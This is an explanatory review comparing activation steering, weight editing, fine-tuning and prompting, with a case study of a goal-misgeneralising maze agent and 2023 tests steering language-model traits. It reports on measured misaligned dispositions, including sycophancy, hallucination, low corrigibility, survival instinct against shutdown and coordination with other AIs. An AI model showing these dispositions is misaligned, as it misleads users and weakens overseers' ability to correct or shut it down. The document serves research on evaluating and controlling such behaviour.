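# Activation steering and weight editing compared with fine-tuning and prompting

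## What is being compared, and what makes a comparison fair

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers, called activations, last only for that computation. A language model handles text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words), and each token has its own list of activations at every layer.

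Someone who wants a trained network to behave differently can change its input, its weights or its activations. With language models, people have usually written better instructions or trained the model further. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also altered activations and weights directly, often with a tiny fraction of the computation that training requires. It is hard to tell whether these direct interventions work as well. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, observe that studies of activation methods mostly compare one such method with another, or with prompting, and seldom with further training.

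### The four families

Prompting changes a model's behaviour only through the text in its input, and the effect lasts only while that text is there. An instruction is enough, but the prompt can also include worked examples, a practice called in-context learning. Results can vary widely with the phrasing of the instruction and even the order of the examples. Prompting also requires a model that follows written instructions, so it can't be used on an agent that sees only the pixels of a game.

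Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on examples of the new behaviour, anywhere from dozens to many thousands. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the desired text more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the total change contains as many numbers as the model itself. The change applies to every later input, and the only sure way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

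Because full fine-tuning is expensive for large models, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W → W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often below ten. In practice a constant also scales BA. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W, so the model runs as fast as before, and can later subtract BA to recover W. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix shrank the file storing one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

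Activation steering leaves the text and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. In the simplest version a researcher picks one layer and adds the same list of numbers to its activation at every token:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, which is meant to represent a concept, trait or goal, and α is the steering strength. A larger positive α pushes the activation further towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. Steering lasts only while a program keeps adding the vector, so stopping the additions restores the original model.

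The most common way to compute v is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on examples that have a property and averages the activations, does the same with examples that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first. This can take very little data. Some early work used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these methods, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

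Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for examples with the property and (1, 1) for examples without it. The steering vector is the difference, v = (2, 0). If a new input has activations (1, 2), steering at a strength of α = 0.5 changes them to (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 2). If the researcher first scaled v to length one, as AxBench does, v would be (1, 0) and the same change would need α = 1. A strength of 1 may therefore mean quite different interventions in different studies.

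A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of features, under a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person could name, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and an automated pipeline writes a short description of each. Each feature has an encoder direction, used to detect the feature in an activation, and a decoder direction, which the feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the activation. To steer with the feature, a researcher takes the decoder direction as v and adds αv as before. This method doesn't require collecting examples of the concept, but someone has to find the right feature, and a misleading description will lead to the wrong vector.

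Researchers can also train v with the same gradient method used in fine-tuning, while keeping the model's weights frozen. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) goes further and trains a small function that modifies activations. Steering of this kind is hard to distinguish from fine-tuning, so a verdict on "steering" means little unless the reader knows how the vector was obtained.

Weight editing, the last family, computes a change to the weights directly, without training the edited model on examples. Some edits target one fact. These locate-then-edit methods pick the matrices that supposedly store the fact and solve for a small change to them. Others add or subtract a task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from. Still others remove something the model learned. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) includes a training-free method that uses activations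 to estimate which components of the weights serve one class of examples, then suppresses them. The data needed ranges from a single sentence stating the new fact to the full training set behind a task vector. Like fine-tuning, an edit persists and acts on every input. Anyone who kept a record of the change can undo it by subtracting it.

These interventions differ in how many numbers they involve. In a layer of width 4,000, a steering vector has 4,000 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count for LoRA as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, so rank 4 on one square matrix comes to 4 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 32,000. The matrix itself has 16 million. The interventions also differ in whether the change depends on the input. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same αv to every input, much like a change to a bias term (a constant that a layer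 adds to its output). LoRA adds BAx, where x is the input to the matrix, so the amount added varies with the input.

Ostermann and colleagues use such contrasts to recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, prompting for quick and exploratory work, and steering when the change should be temporary or conditional. This advice is sensible, but they rate the methods by a qualitative reading of earlier papers and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive", so it cannot replace experiments that compare the methods directly.

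### What a fair comparison holds equal

Such experiments can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the methods, the oldest being unequal models and data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier comparisons with this problem. One fine-tuned smaller models and prompted larger ones. In the other, the fine-tuned model was larger, and the prompts lacked data that a third, instruction-tuned model had received. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. The supposed advantage of prompting on unfamiliar test data disappeared, and the two approaches generalised about equally well, with large variation in both.

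Equal data is harder to define when steering is one of the methods compared, because the methods cannot all use the same kind of data. A difference in means needs examples with and without the concept, while fine-tuning in AxBench used only the examples with it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports a carefully matched design in which every method has rank 1 and acts at every token, but the steering methods still used one dataset to find the vector and a second to tune its strength. LoRA and ReFT trained only on the second, because they learn from finished responses and not from labels on prompts. The best an experimenter can do is probably to make the same pool of examples available for every method and report what each one used.

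A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort, and the distortion caused by uneven tuning is well documented. Training requires a learning rate, which sets the size of the step by which each update moves the weights. Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA and reported large gains over the original. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), however, plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the variants when tested over the full range of learning rates. At a very low rate of one millionth, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.82. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about a hundred times larger, so it can learn at a rate at which plain LoRA hardly learns. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, similarly found that nine variants all peaked within 1 to 2 per cent of one another once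 each had its own best learning rate. Of the 64 earlier papers they checked, 46 had presented results at one fixed rate.

Both studies compared one form of fine-tuning with another. The problem is very likely to be worse between families, where the methods have less in common and a team usually knows its own method best. One remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave every pairing of method and training objective 72 tuning runs on their smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. Even so, they concede that a longer search might have improved the results for LoRA and ReFT, so equal budgets do not guarantee that each method gets equally close to its best.

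Steering strength also has to be tuned. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model stops answering the question, so researchers try a range of strengths and keep the best. They should choose the strength on different examples from those they report, because otherwise the reported score will tend to be too high. AxBench tries 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, chooses the strength on five of them and scores it on the other five. If all 14 strengths were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent random noise, the highest score would still be, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations above the true value. A prompt with no strength to select doesn't get this advantage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chose one strength per method on the full evaluation set for part of its work, and acknowledges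 that this may introduce some optimism. The bias is smaller with one choice per method than with one per concept, but it still favours methods that have a strength to choose.

A fair comparison also depends on how success is measured. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and many early tests of steering relied on them. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes from its developers. When asked to authorise a change to a more formal tone, the steered model did so if it was given two lettered options. Without the options, it answered that it could not alter its tone without proper authorisation. This is only one prompt, but in the wider test on open-ended questions, steering likewise made uncorrigible answers somewhat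 less likely without making corrigible ones more likely.

Pres and colleagues also warn against judging a steering vector by a single output. They steered the model towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about buying a car now or a better one later. The completion was far-sighted, which suggested that the vector had failed. But the word that led to the patient answer and a word that led to the impatient one each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could have reversed the result. They therefore ask for open-ended tests that take these probabilities into account, allow comparison across behaviours and include the unmodified model as a baseline.

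A method can succeed at its target and harm something else, so a fair comparison must also measure side effects. Yang and colleagues define a side effect as the unsteered model's score on some ability minus the steered model's score on the same prompts. They measure side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, resistance to misuse, social bias and several other things, and repeat the measurements across the strengths of each adjustable method. If each method is tested at only one strength, a method may look more effective merely because it was applied more strongly, or safer because it was applied more weakly. A curve of harm against effect lets a reader compare two methods at the same level of effect. How to add up different harms remains open to dispute. Yang and colleagues give eleven measures equal weight in their main comparison, but someone who cares mostly about safety could reasonably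 choose other weights.

### The wanted output and the retrained agent

All of this concerns how to test fairly whether the changed model produces the wanted output. A separate question is whether it behaves on new inputs the way a model trained for the new objective would.

In the two-dimensional example, steering and a LoRA can give the same result on one input and different results on another. Steering turned the activation (1, 2) into (2, 2). A rank-1 LoRA can do the same on a layer that passes its input through unchanged. If B is the column (1, 0) and A is the row (0, 0.5), the LoRA adds (1, 0) to the input (1, 2) and gives (2, 2). On the input (1, −2), steering still adds (1, 0) and gives (2, −2), but the LoRA subtracts (1, 0) and gives (0, −2). A test that used only the first input would find no difference between the two.

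The same thing can happen with whole behaviours. Suppose an agent that has learned to fetch red blocks is edited to fetch blue ones. In a room with one block of each colour, it goes to the blue block, so the edit appears to work. If the blue block is behind a door, an agent trained from the start to fetch blue blocks would presumably open the door. The edited agent might do the same, or it might wander or go back to the red block. To find out whether the edit replaced the goal or only redirected the agent in familiar rooms, we have to compare the edited agent with one trained to fetch blue blocks.

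This standard is already common in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training examples from a finished model. The reference there is a model trained from scratch without those examples. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* calls it the "gold standard", and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes its behaviour as the goal for methods that need less computation. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) defines the standard formally. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models, and the definition therefore compares the distribution of edited models with the distribution of retrained ones. Two numbers, ε and δ, limit how far apart the distributions may be. When both are very small, the edited and retrained models are nearly indistinguishable.

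Unlearning removes something, whereas steering an agent usually aims to add something new, so the standard of comparison with a retrained agent needs adjustment. An experimenter has to choose the new objective and how long to train on it. Several retrained agents are better than one, because two of them might differ from each other as much as the edited agent differs from one of them. The comparison also requires the training that the edit was meant to avoid. A match doesn't prove that the edit is good, because training on a new objective can itself produce unwanted habits. An edited agent that differs from the retrained one may be better.

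## A case study of one agent: steering a maze-solving network

In 2023 researchers redirected a maze-solving agent by changing its activations, in some tests by changing a single number. Mazes suit such experiments because the agent's choices are easy to see. The researchers took the agent, already trained, from an earlier project on how training can instil the wrong goal.

### An agent with two destinations

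In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. One agent, a mouse in a maze, earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese can be anywhere in the standard version of the game, but during training they always put it in the top-right corner. When they later moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same reward during training, so the rewards did not favour learning one goal over the other. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal.

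They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the agent trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent is a network with 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

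When the cheese can be anywhere, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes heads for the corner and occasionally reaches neither. Mini and colleagues studied this choice at "decision squares". Their mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and its paths to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first. The decision square is where they split. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse's route doesn't show which destination attracts it.

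Out of 10,000 random mazes, Mini and colleagues kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the 5×5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because it makes no difference to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The data also fit a single rule that weighs the distances against one another, since such a rule would be just as predictable.

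### Redirecting the agent with one activation

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through it. The layer's activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, for 32,768 numbers in all. Each position in a grid roughly corresponds to a place in the maze. By moving the cheese and looking at plots of the activations, the researchers found 11 channels whose positive values moved with the cheese.

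They then tested whether these channels affect behaviour because they carry the cheese's position. They ran the network on one maze, copied the values of the 11 channels into a run on another maze, and let the network finish its computation. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, copying should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they were the same. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

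Another measure showed a weaker contrast. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88 per cent when it had its cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively. So the cheese channels affected behaviour more than the random ones even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. They also note that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

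The most striking intervention changed a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels. The researchers chose a target square, set the activation at the corresponding grid position to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers in the layer unchanged. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6 in this channel, so the edit is roughly nine times as strong. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. But it sometimes ignored the target too, and it was harder to steer to targets far from its usual route to the corner.

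To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square of a maze in turn and looked at the direct path from the start to that square. If p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the right action at each of the t steps, the score is their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, each with a weaker value of +1.0. These are averages per step, not success rates. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the path without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time; at 0.695, it would do so about 2.6 per cent of the time. It could still arrive much more often, because it can turn back after a wrong step. The scores may also overstate the edits' effect a little, since the researchers tuned the strengths to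 raise this measure and the target never had to compete with real cheese.

Mini and colleagues also put real cheese on each target square without editing the network. This worked better than either edit. They conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, outside the 11 channels.

### Two vectors that each work in one direction

The same team also steered the agent with vectors that covered the whole layer. To make the "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector at every step through the maze. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. The activations are different at every other square, so it was unclear whether the subtraction would work there.

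Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

The "top-right vector" came from another pair of mazes. The researchers took a maze where walls block the way to the extreme top-right corner, opened a path to it, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (A formula in the paper reverses the subtraction, but the paper's illustration and a blog post by Turner, who supervised the project, support this order.) Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it had almost no effect. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

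The vector's effect varied with its strength and the maze. In one maze, Turner found a slight effect at a strength of 0.5 and a strong one at 1. At 20, the mouse became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. The vector had no effect in one of the smallest mazes.

The asymmetries bear on whether the researchers had found the agent's goal. If the cheese vector measured how strongly cheese attracts the mouse, adding it should have increased cheese-seeking, at least in mazes where the mouse would otherwise have walked past the cheese. The vector seems instead to represent cheese at a particular place. It works in a different maze only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector often has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, although Mini and colleagues show at least one maze where it does not. On this view,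 adding the vector does nothing because the network has already detected the cheese.

A similar explanation may work for the top-right vector. Perhaps it represents an open path to a particular place. The original maze has no such path, so adding the vector supplies one, but subtracting it has little effect because there is no path to remove. One of Turner's results fits this idea. When he applied a vector from a small maze to a larger one, the mouse went to the middle. The game pads small mazes with walls on all sides, so the corner of a small maze is near the middle of a large one. Mini and colleagues suggest that adding the vector raises the priority of going to the corner, but then subtracting it should lower that priority. Turner wrote that he did not know why the subtraction failed, and the explanation given here is only a conjecture.

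If this is right, the edits mostly changed what the network detects in the maze and left its response to cheese intact. An agent retrained to go somewhere else would presumably still detect the cheese but no longer go to it. In many mazes, the edited and retrained agents would take the same route. They would behave differently if the new objective were to avoid the cheese, because the edited agent couldn't detect the cheese to steer around it.

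### The missing retrained agent

Mini and colleagues compare the edited agent with the original agent and with the original agent in an altered maze. Their results show that an edit can imitate a change in the input, though imperfectly. The study does not include a comparison with an agent retrained on a new objective, so whether an edit can replace training remains open.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks that give some idea of what a proper comparison would involve. Each was trained with cheese in a top-right region of a different size, from 1×1 to 15×15. As the region grew, the agents became better at finding cheese placed anywhere, although they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. When Mini and colleagues repeated their statistical analysis on 13 of the networks, all 13 were less likely to go to cheese that was far from the corner, including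 the one trained on the 15×15 region.

The 1×1 network never detours to reach the cheese, and subtracting the cheese vector from the 5×5 network is supposed to make it equally indifferent. A researcher could test this by running both on the same new mazes and checking whether they choose the same actions, at the decision squares and everywhere else. The 15×15 network, in contrast, shows how training on more varied mazes can make an agent seek cheese. Adding the cheese vector to the 5×5 network does not give it the same tendency, because that edit has no effect.

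Turner also tried the cheese vector on other networks in the set. Before looking at the results, he gave an 80 per cent probability that it would clearly work on at least seven of the other 14. Judging by eye, he concluded that it worked on all of them except the 1×1 network, which had no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2×2 result was ambiguous and the 14×14 result was less clean. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on a lucky choice of network, but he compared each edited network only with its own unedited version.

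Even a comparison across the 15 networks couldn't separate the effect of the cheese region from chance in training. The networks come from separate training runs, with only one for each region size, and none of them is the 5×5 network trained further.

A better experiment would start with several copies of the 5×5 network. The researchers would edit one copy by subtracting the cheese vector and train the others further, with cheese placed at random and the reward always in the top-right corner, using a different random seed for each. After tuning the strength of the edit and the length of training on one set of mazes, they would test every copy on mazes none of them had seen. They would record the action probabilities at each decision square and how often the mouse got stuck or wandered. They would then check whether the edited copy differs from the retrained copies more than the retrained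 copies differ from one another.

The experiment should also compare what each method requires once the agent is running. To use a cheese vector in a new maze, someone has to supply a picture of that maze with the cheese removed, or reuse a vector from a maze with cheese in nearly the same place. A retrained agent needs only the ordinary picture, but retraining takes time and rewards, while computing the cheese vector takes two runs of the network.

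Retraining would probably be a strong competitor. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Researchers have also continued to test training-based remedies in the maze. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) trains a reward model on a language model's preferences, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reimplements the maze with a simpler layout. So the environment and training methods for the missing experiment already exist.

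### Steering against further training in a smaller world

At least one later study comes close to this design. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained an agent to cross a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the same goal. They introduced a preference for one route only after training, then steered or fine-tuned the same trained network towards that preference, using the original agent's attempts as data.

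One steering method used the difference in mean activations between successful trips along the two routes, and it barely changed the agent's choices. The network has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever route the agent is about to take, and their difference there is zero. The activations differ only once the agent is already on one route or the other, so the vector describes the result of the choice rather than its cause.

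Their own method uses a gradient to find the vector:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of the agent's action a given its observation o, and the gradient ∇ₕ is the direction to move the activations h to make that action more likely. G is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Each update changes v to make an action more likely if it led to the preferred route and less likely if it led to the other. Steering then adds v to the activations in the usual way. The table gives the probability that the agent took each route when that route was preferred.

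| Method | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Gradient-based steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Fine-tuning did better on both routes, though on the upper one the difference is well within the variation between runs. In another test, Poupart and colleagues scaled each method so that it changed the action probabilities by about the same overall amount. The agent then took the upper route with a probability of 0.83 after fine-tuning, which changed 484 numbers, and 0.80 with gradient-based steering, which changed 32.

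The difference in means fails here, which helps explain why it worked in the maze. The cheese vector copies the effect of removing the cheese from the picture. In the grid, no change in the picture corresponds to preferring the upper route, so a vector has no such effect to copy. If this holds more widely, simple vectors should work best when some input already produces the desired behaviour, and a new objective with no such input will require some form of training signal.

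Steering also affected squares where the new preference was irrelevant. At the start, the average probability of moving up rose from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. But in the top-right square, where the agent needs to move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75. Poupart and colleagues do not give these figures for the fine-tuned agent, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning had the same side effect.

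Their fine-tuned agent is also a poor substitute for a properly retrained one. It received only three updates, all on the same batch of attempts. More updates on that batch made it worse, but ordinary reinforcement learning would have collected new attempts as the agent changed. The grid was the same in training and testing, so the experiment didn't test unseen mazes.

Poupart and colleagues took a chess network that predicts human moves and steered it towards the solutions of three kinds of tactical puzzle, using 40 puzzles of each kind. On unseen puzzles, steering improved the log-probability of the correct move by 0.403 on average and fine-tuning by 0.382, but the ranking changed with other versions of the network. In simulated football, they tried to increase the number of passes completed by a team that rarely passed. The original team completed 6 per match on average. Steering raised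 this to about 30 and LoRA to 32, but full fine-tuning left it at about 5. The results varied greatly from match to match. Since full fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that LoRA can, its failure here probably reflects the short training and the limit on how far the action probabilities could change.

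## Tests of single traits: truthfulness, sycophancy and similar dispositions

Some traits of a language model, such as truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), appear only in its text. In 2023, two teams steered such traits one at a time and compared the results with prompting and fine-tuning. The models they used are now old and small, and later work has shown that the effects vary a lot around the averages they reported.

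### Truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model, give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model often answered falsely, but a simple classifier using only its activations was much better at telling true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues suspected that the activations contained information that the model's answers did not reflect.

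Their method changes the activations of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every head, they recorded the activations at the end of many true and false answers and trained a linear classifier to separate the two. The best classifier was right 83.3 per cent of the time on answers it had not seen, while many did no better than guessing. They then selected the K heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted each one while the model wrote its answer:

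x → x + ασθ

Here x is the head's activation, θ is the direction of the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α is the steering strength. The final settings, chosen after trying a range of values, were 48 heads and a strength of 15, which shifts each head's activation by 15 standard deviations along θ. A user can also store this fixed shift in the model's bias terms, which turns the steering into a small weight edit.

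In the main comparison, every method learned from about 5 per cent of the questions, because a prompt couldn't hold more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights to make true answers more probable and false ones less so, and mixed in ordinary web text to preserve the model's general ability. Two other language models judged whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the two rates so that a model can't score well by always saying "I have no comment", which is never false. All figures in the table are percentages.

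| Method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| Steering | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and steering | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

Steering beat fine-tuning on the main score because its answers were more informative, although the two methods produced true answers about equally often. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives an informative rate of about 77 per cent for fine-tuning and 89 per cent for steering. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the input, beat both methods, and adding steering to it raised the score by only about two points.

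The fine-tuning may have been too light. It left the model's predictions on web text almost unchanged, while steering changed them considerably more. This isn't conclusive, because training on web text would have helped to keep those predictions the same. But a different amount of training might have changed the ranking.

Steering helped Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, much more, raising its main score from 32.5 to 65.1. For this test, however, Li and colleagues used about half the questions to find the directions, and they did not compare steering with few-shot prompting or with fine-tuning for truthfulness.

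### Vectors from pairs of answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They used questions with two lettered answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer's letter at the end, and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired activations over 290 to 1,000 pairs.

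The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the final letter, so the subtraction removes whatever depends only on the question. If each letter marks the behaviour about half the time, the difference between "A" and "B" should average out too. To steer the model, the researchers added the vector at one layer to every token after the user's prompt.

Their multiple-choice score is the probability the model gives to the letter matching the behaviour. On the 13-billion-parameter model, they compared steering with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. For corrigibility, the score was 0.57 without any intervention, 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with steering and 0.93 with both. Steering alone raised the score more than the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours. Compared with the prompt alone, using both raised the score for five behaviours but slightly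 lowered it for refusal and sycophancy.

The prompts were only about a sentence long, and at least one was poor. The sycophancy prompt, "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", does not tell the model to agree with the user. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have had a larger effect.

They also fine-tuned the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on the lettered questions that had produced the vectors. They tested it on new lettered questions and on open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. The table covers their attempts to increase each behaviour, with a steering strength of 1. A high survival-instinct score means that the model accepts being switched off, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

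| Behaviour | Lettered: no change | Lettered: steering | Lettered: fine-tuning | Free text: no change | Free text: steering | Free text: fine-tuning | Free text: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
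| Preference for immediate reward | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone scored higher than steering alone for six of the seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions and for five in free text. Adding the steering vector to the fine-tuned model strengthened corrigibility, hallucination and the preference for immediate reward in free text. It did not increase sycophancy, and it undid the increase in refusals from fine-tuning.

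When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions, it picked the sycophantic answer on only 44 per cent of new ones. They present this as a failure to carry over to free text, but the training had already failed on the multiple-choice task itself. They did not tune the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, which could explain the failure. Steering took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning, so it saved little computation at this scale.

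They also chose which layer to steer using the same test questions as for the reported results, 50 per behaviour, which can inflate the measured effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested the same seven behaviours on four models, but chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and measured the effects on another. The effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets.

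Raj also limited how much accuracy each setting could lose on three general benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7 per cent when the limit was three points.

Some failures at the stricter limit may be noise, because Raj applied the limit to a lower confidence bound rather than to the measured loss. Suppose a setting changes 4 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy would stay the same, but the lower bound on the change would be about one point below zero, so the setting could easily fail.

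### What a multiple-choice score can show

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For a question with two lettered answers, let m be the logit of the letter that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. If we consider only these two letters, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If steering raises m from −3 to −1, p rises from 0.05 to 0.27. The model has moved towards the behaviour, although it would still usually pick the other letter. A multiple-choice score detects such shifts with little compute and without a judge whose biases might affect the result, so it is a good way to find out whether a vector has any effect.

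But the score covers only one token. A free answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each depending on those before it, and the model can hedge, refuse or change the subject, which neither option covers. Part of the effect of a vector computed from lettered questions might also come from the format of those questions.

In the 2023 results, multiple-choice tests can overstate the effect of steering or miss it. For coordination with other AIs, steering raised the probability of the matching letter from 0.30 to 0.75, but the free-text rating reached only 0.94 out of 10. For the preference for immediate reward, the multiple-choice score fell slightly while the free-text rating rose from 1.65 to 4.38. On TruthfulQA, steering raised the main score for written answers by 13 points but multiple-choice accuracy by only 0.2 points.

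In the corrigibility example from Pres and colleagues, steering changed the model's multiple-choice answer but not its open-ended one. This was a hard case because the vector had to overcome a system prompt that told the model never to let its user change it.

Multiple-choice tests may be more reliable for ranking similar methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several ways of computing a steering vector, and the difference in means did best on most datasets in both multiple choice and free text. A researcher could therefore use multiple-choice questions to choose between vectors, even if they give a poor estimate of how much the chosen vector will change free text.

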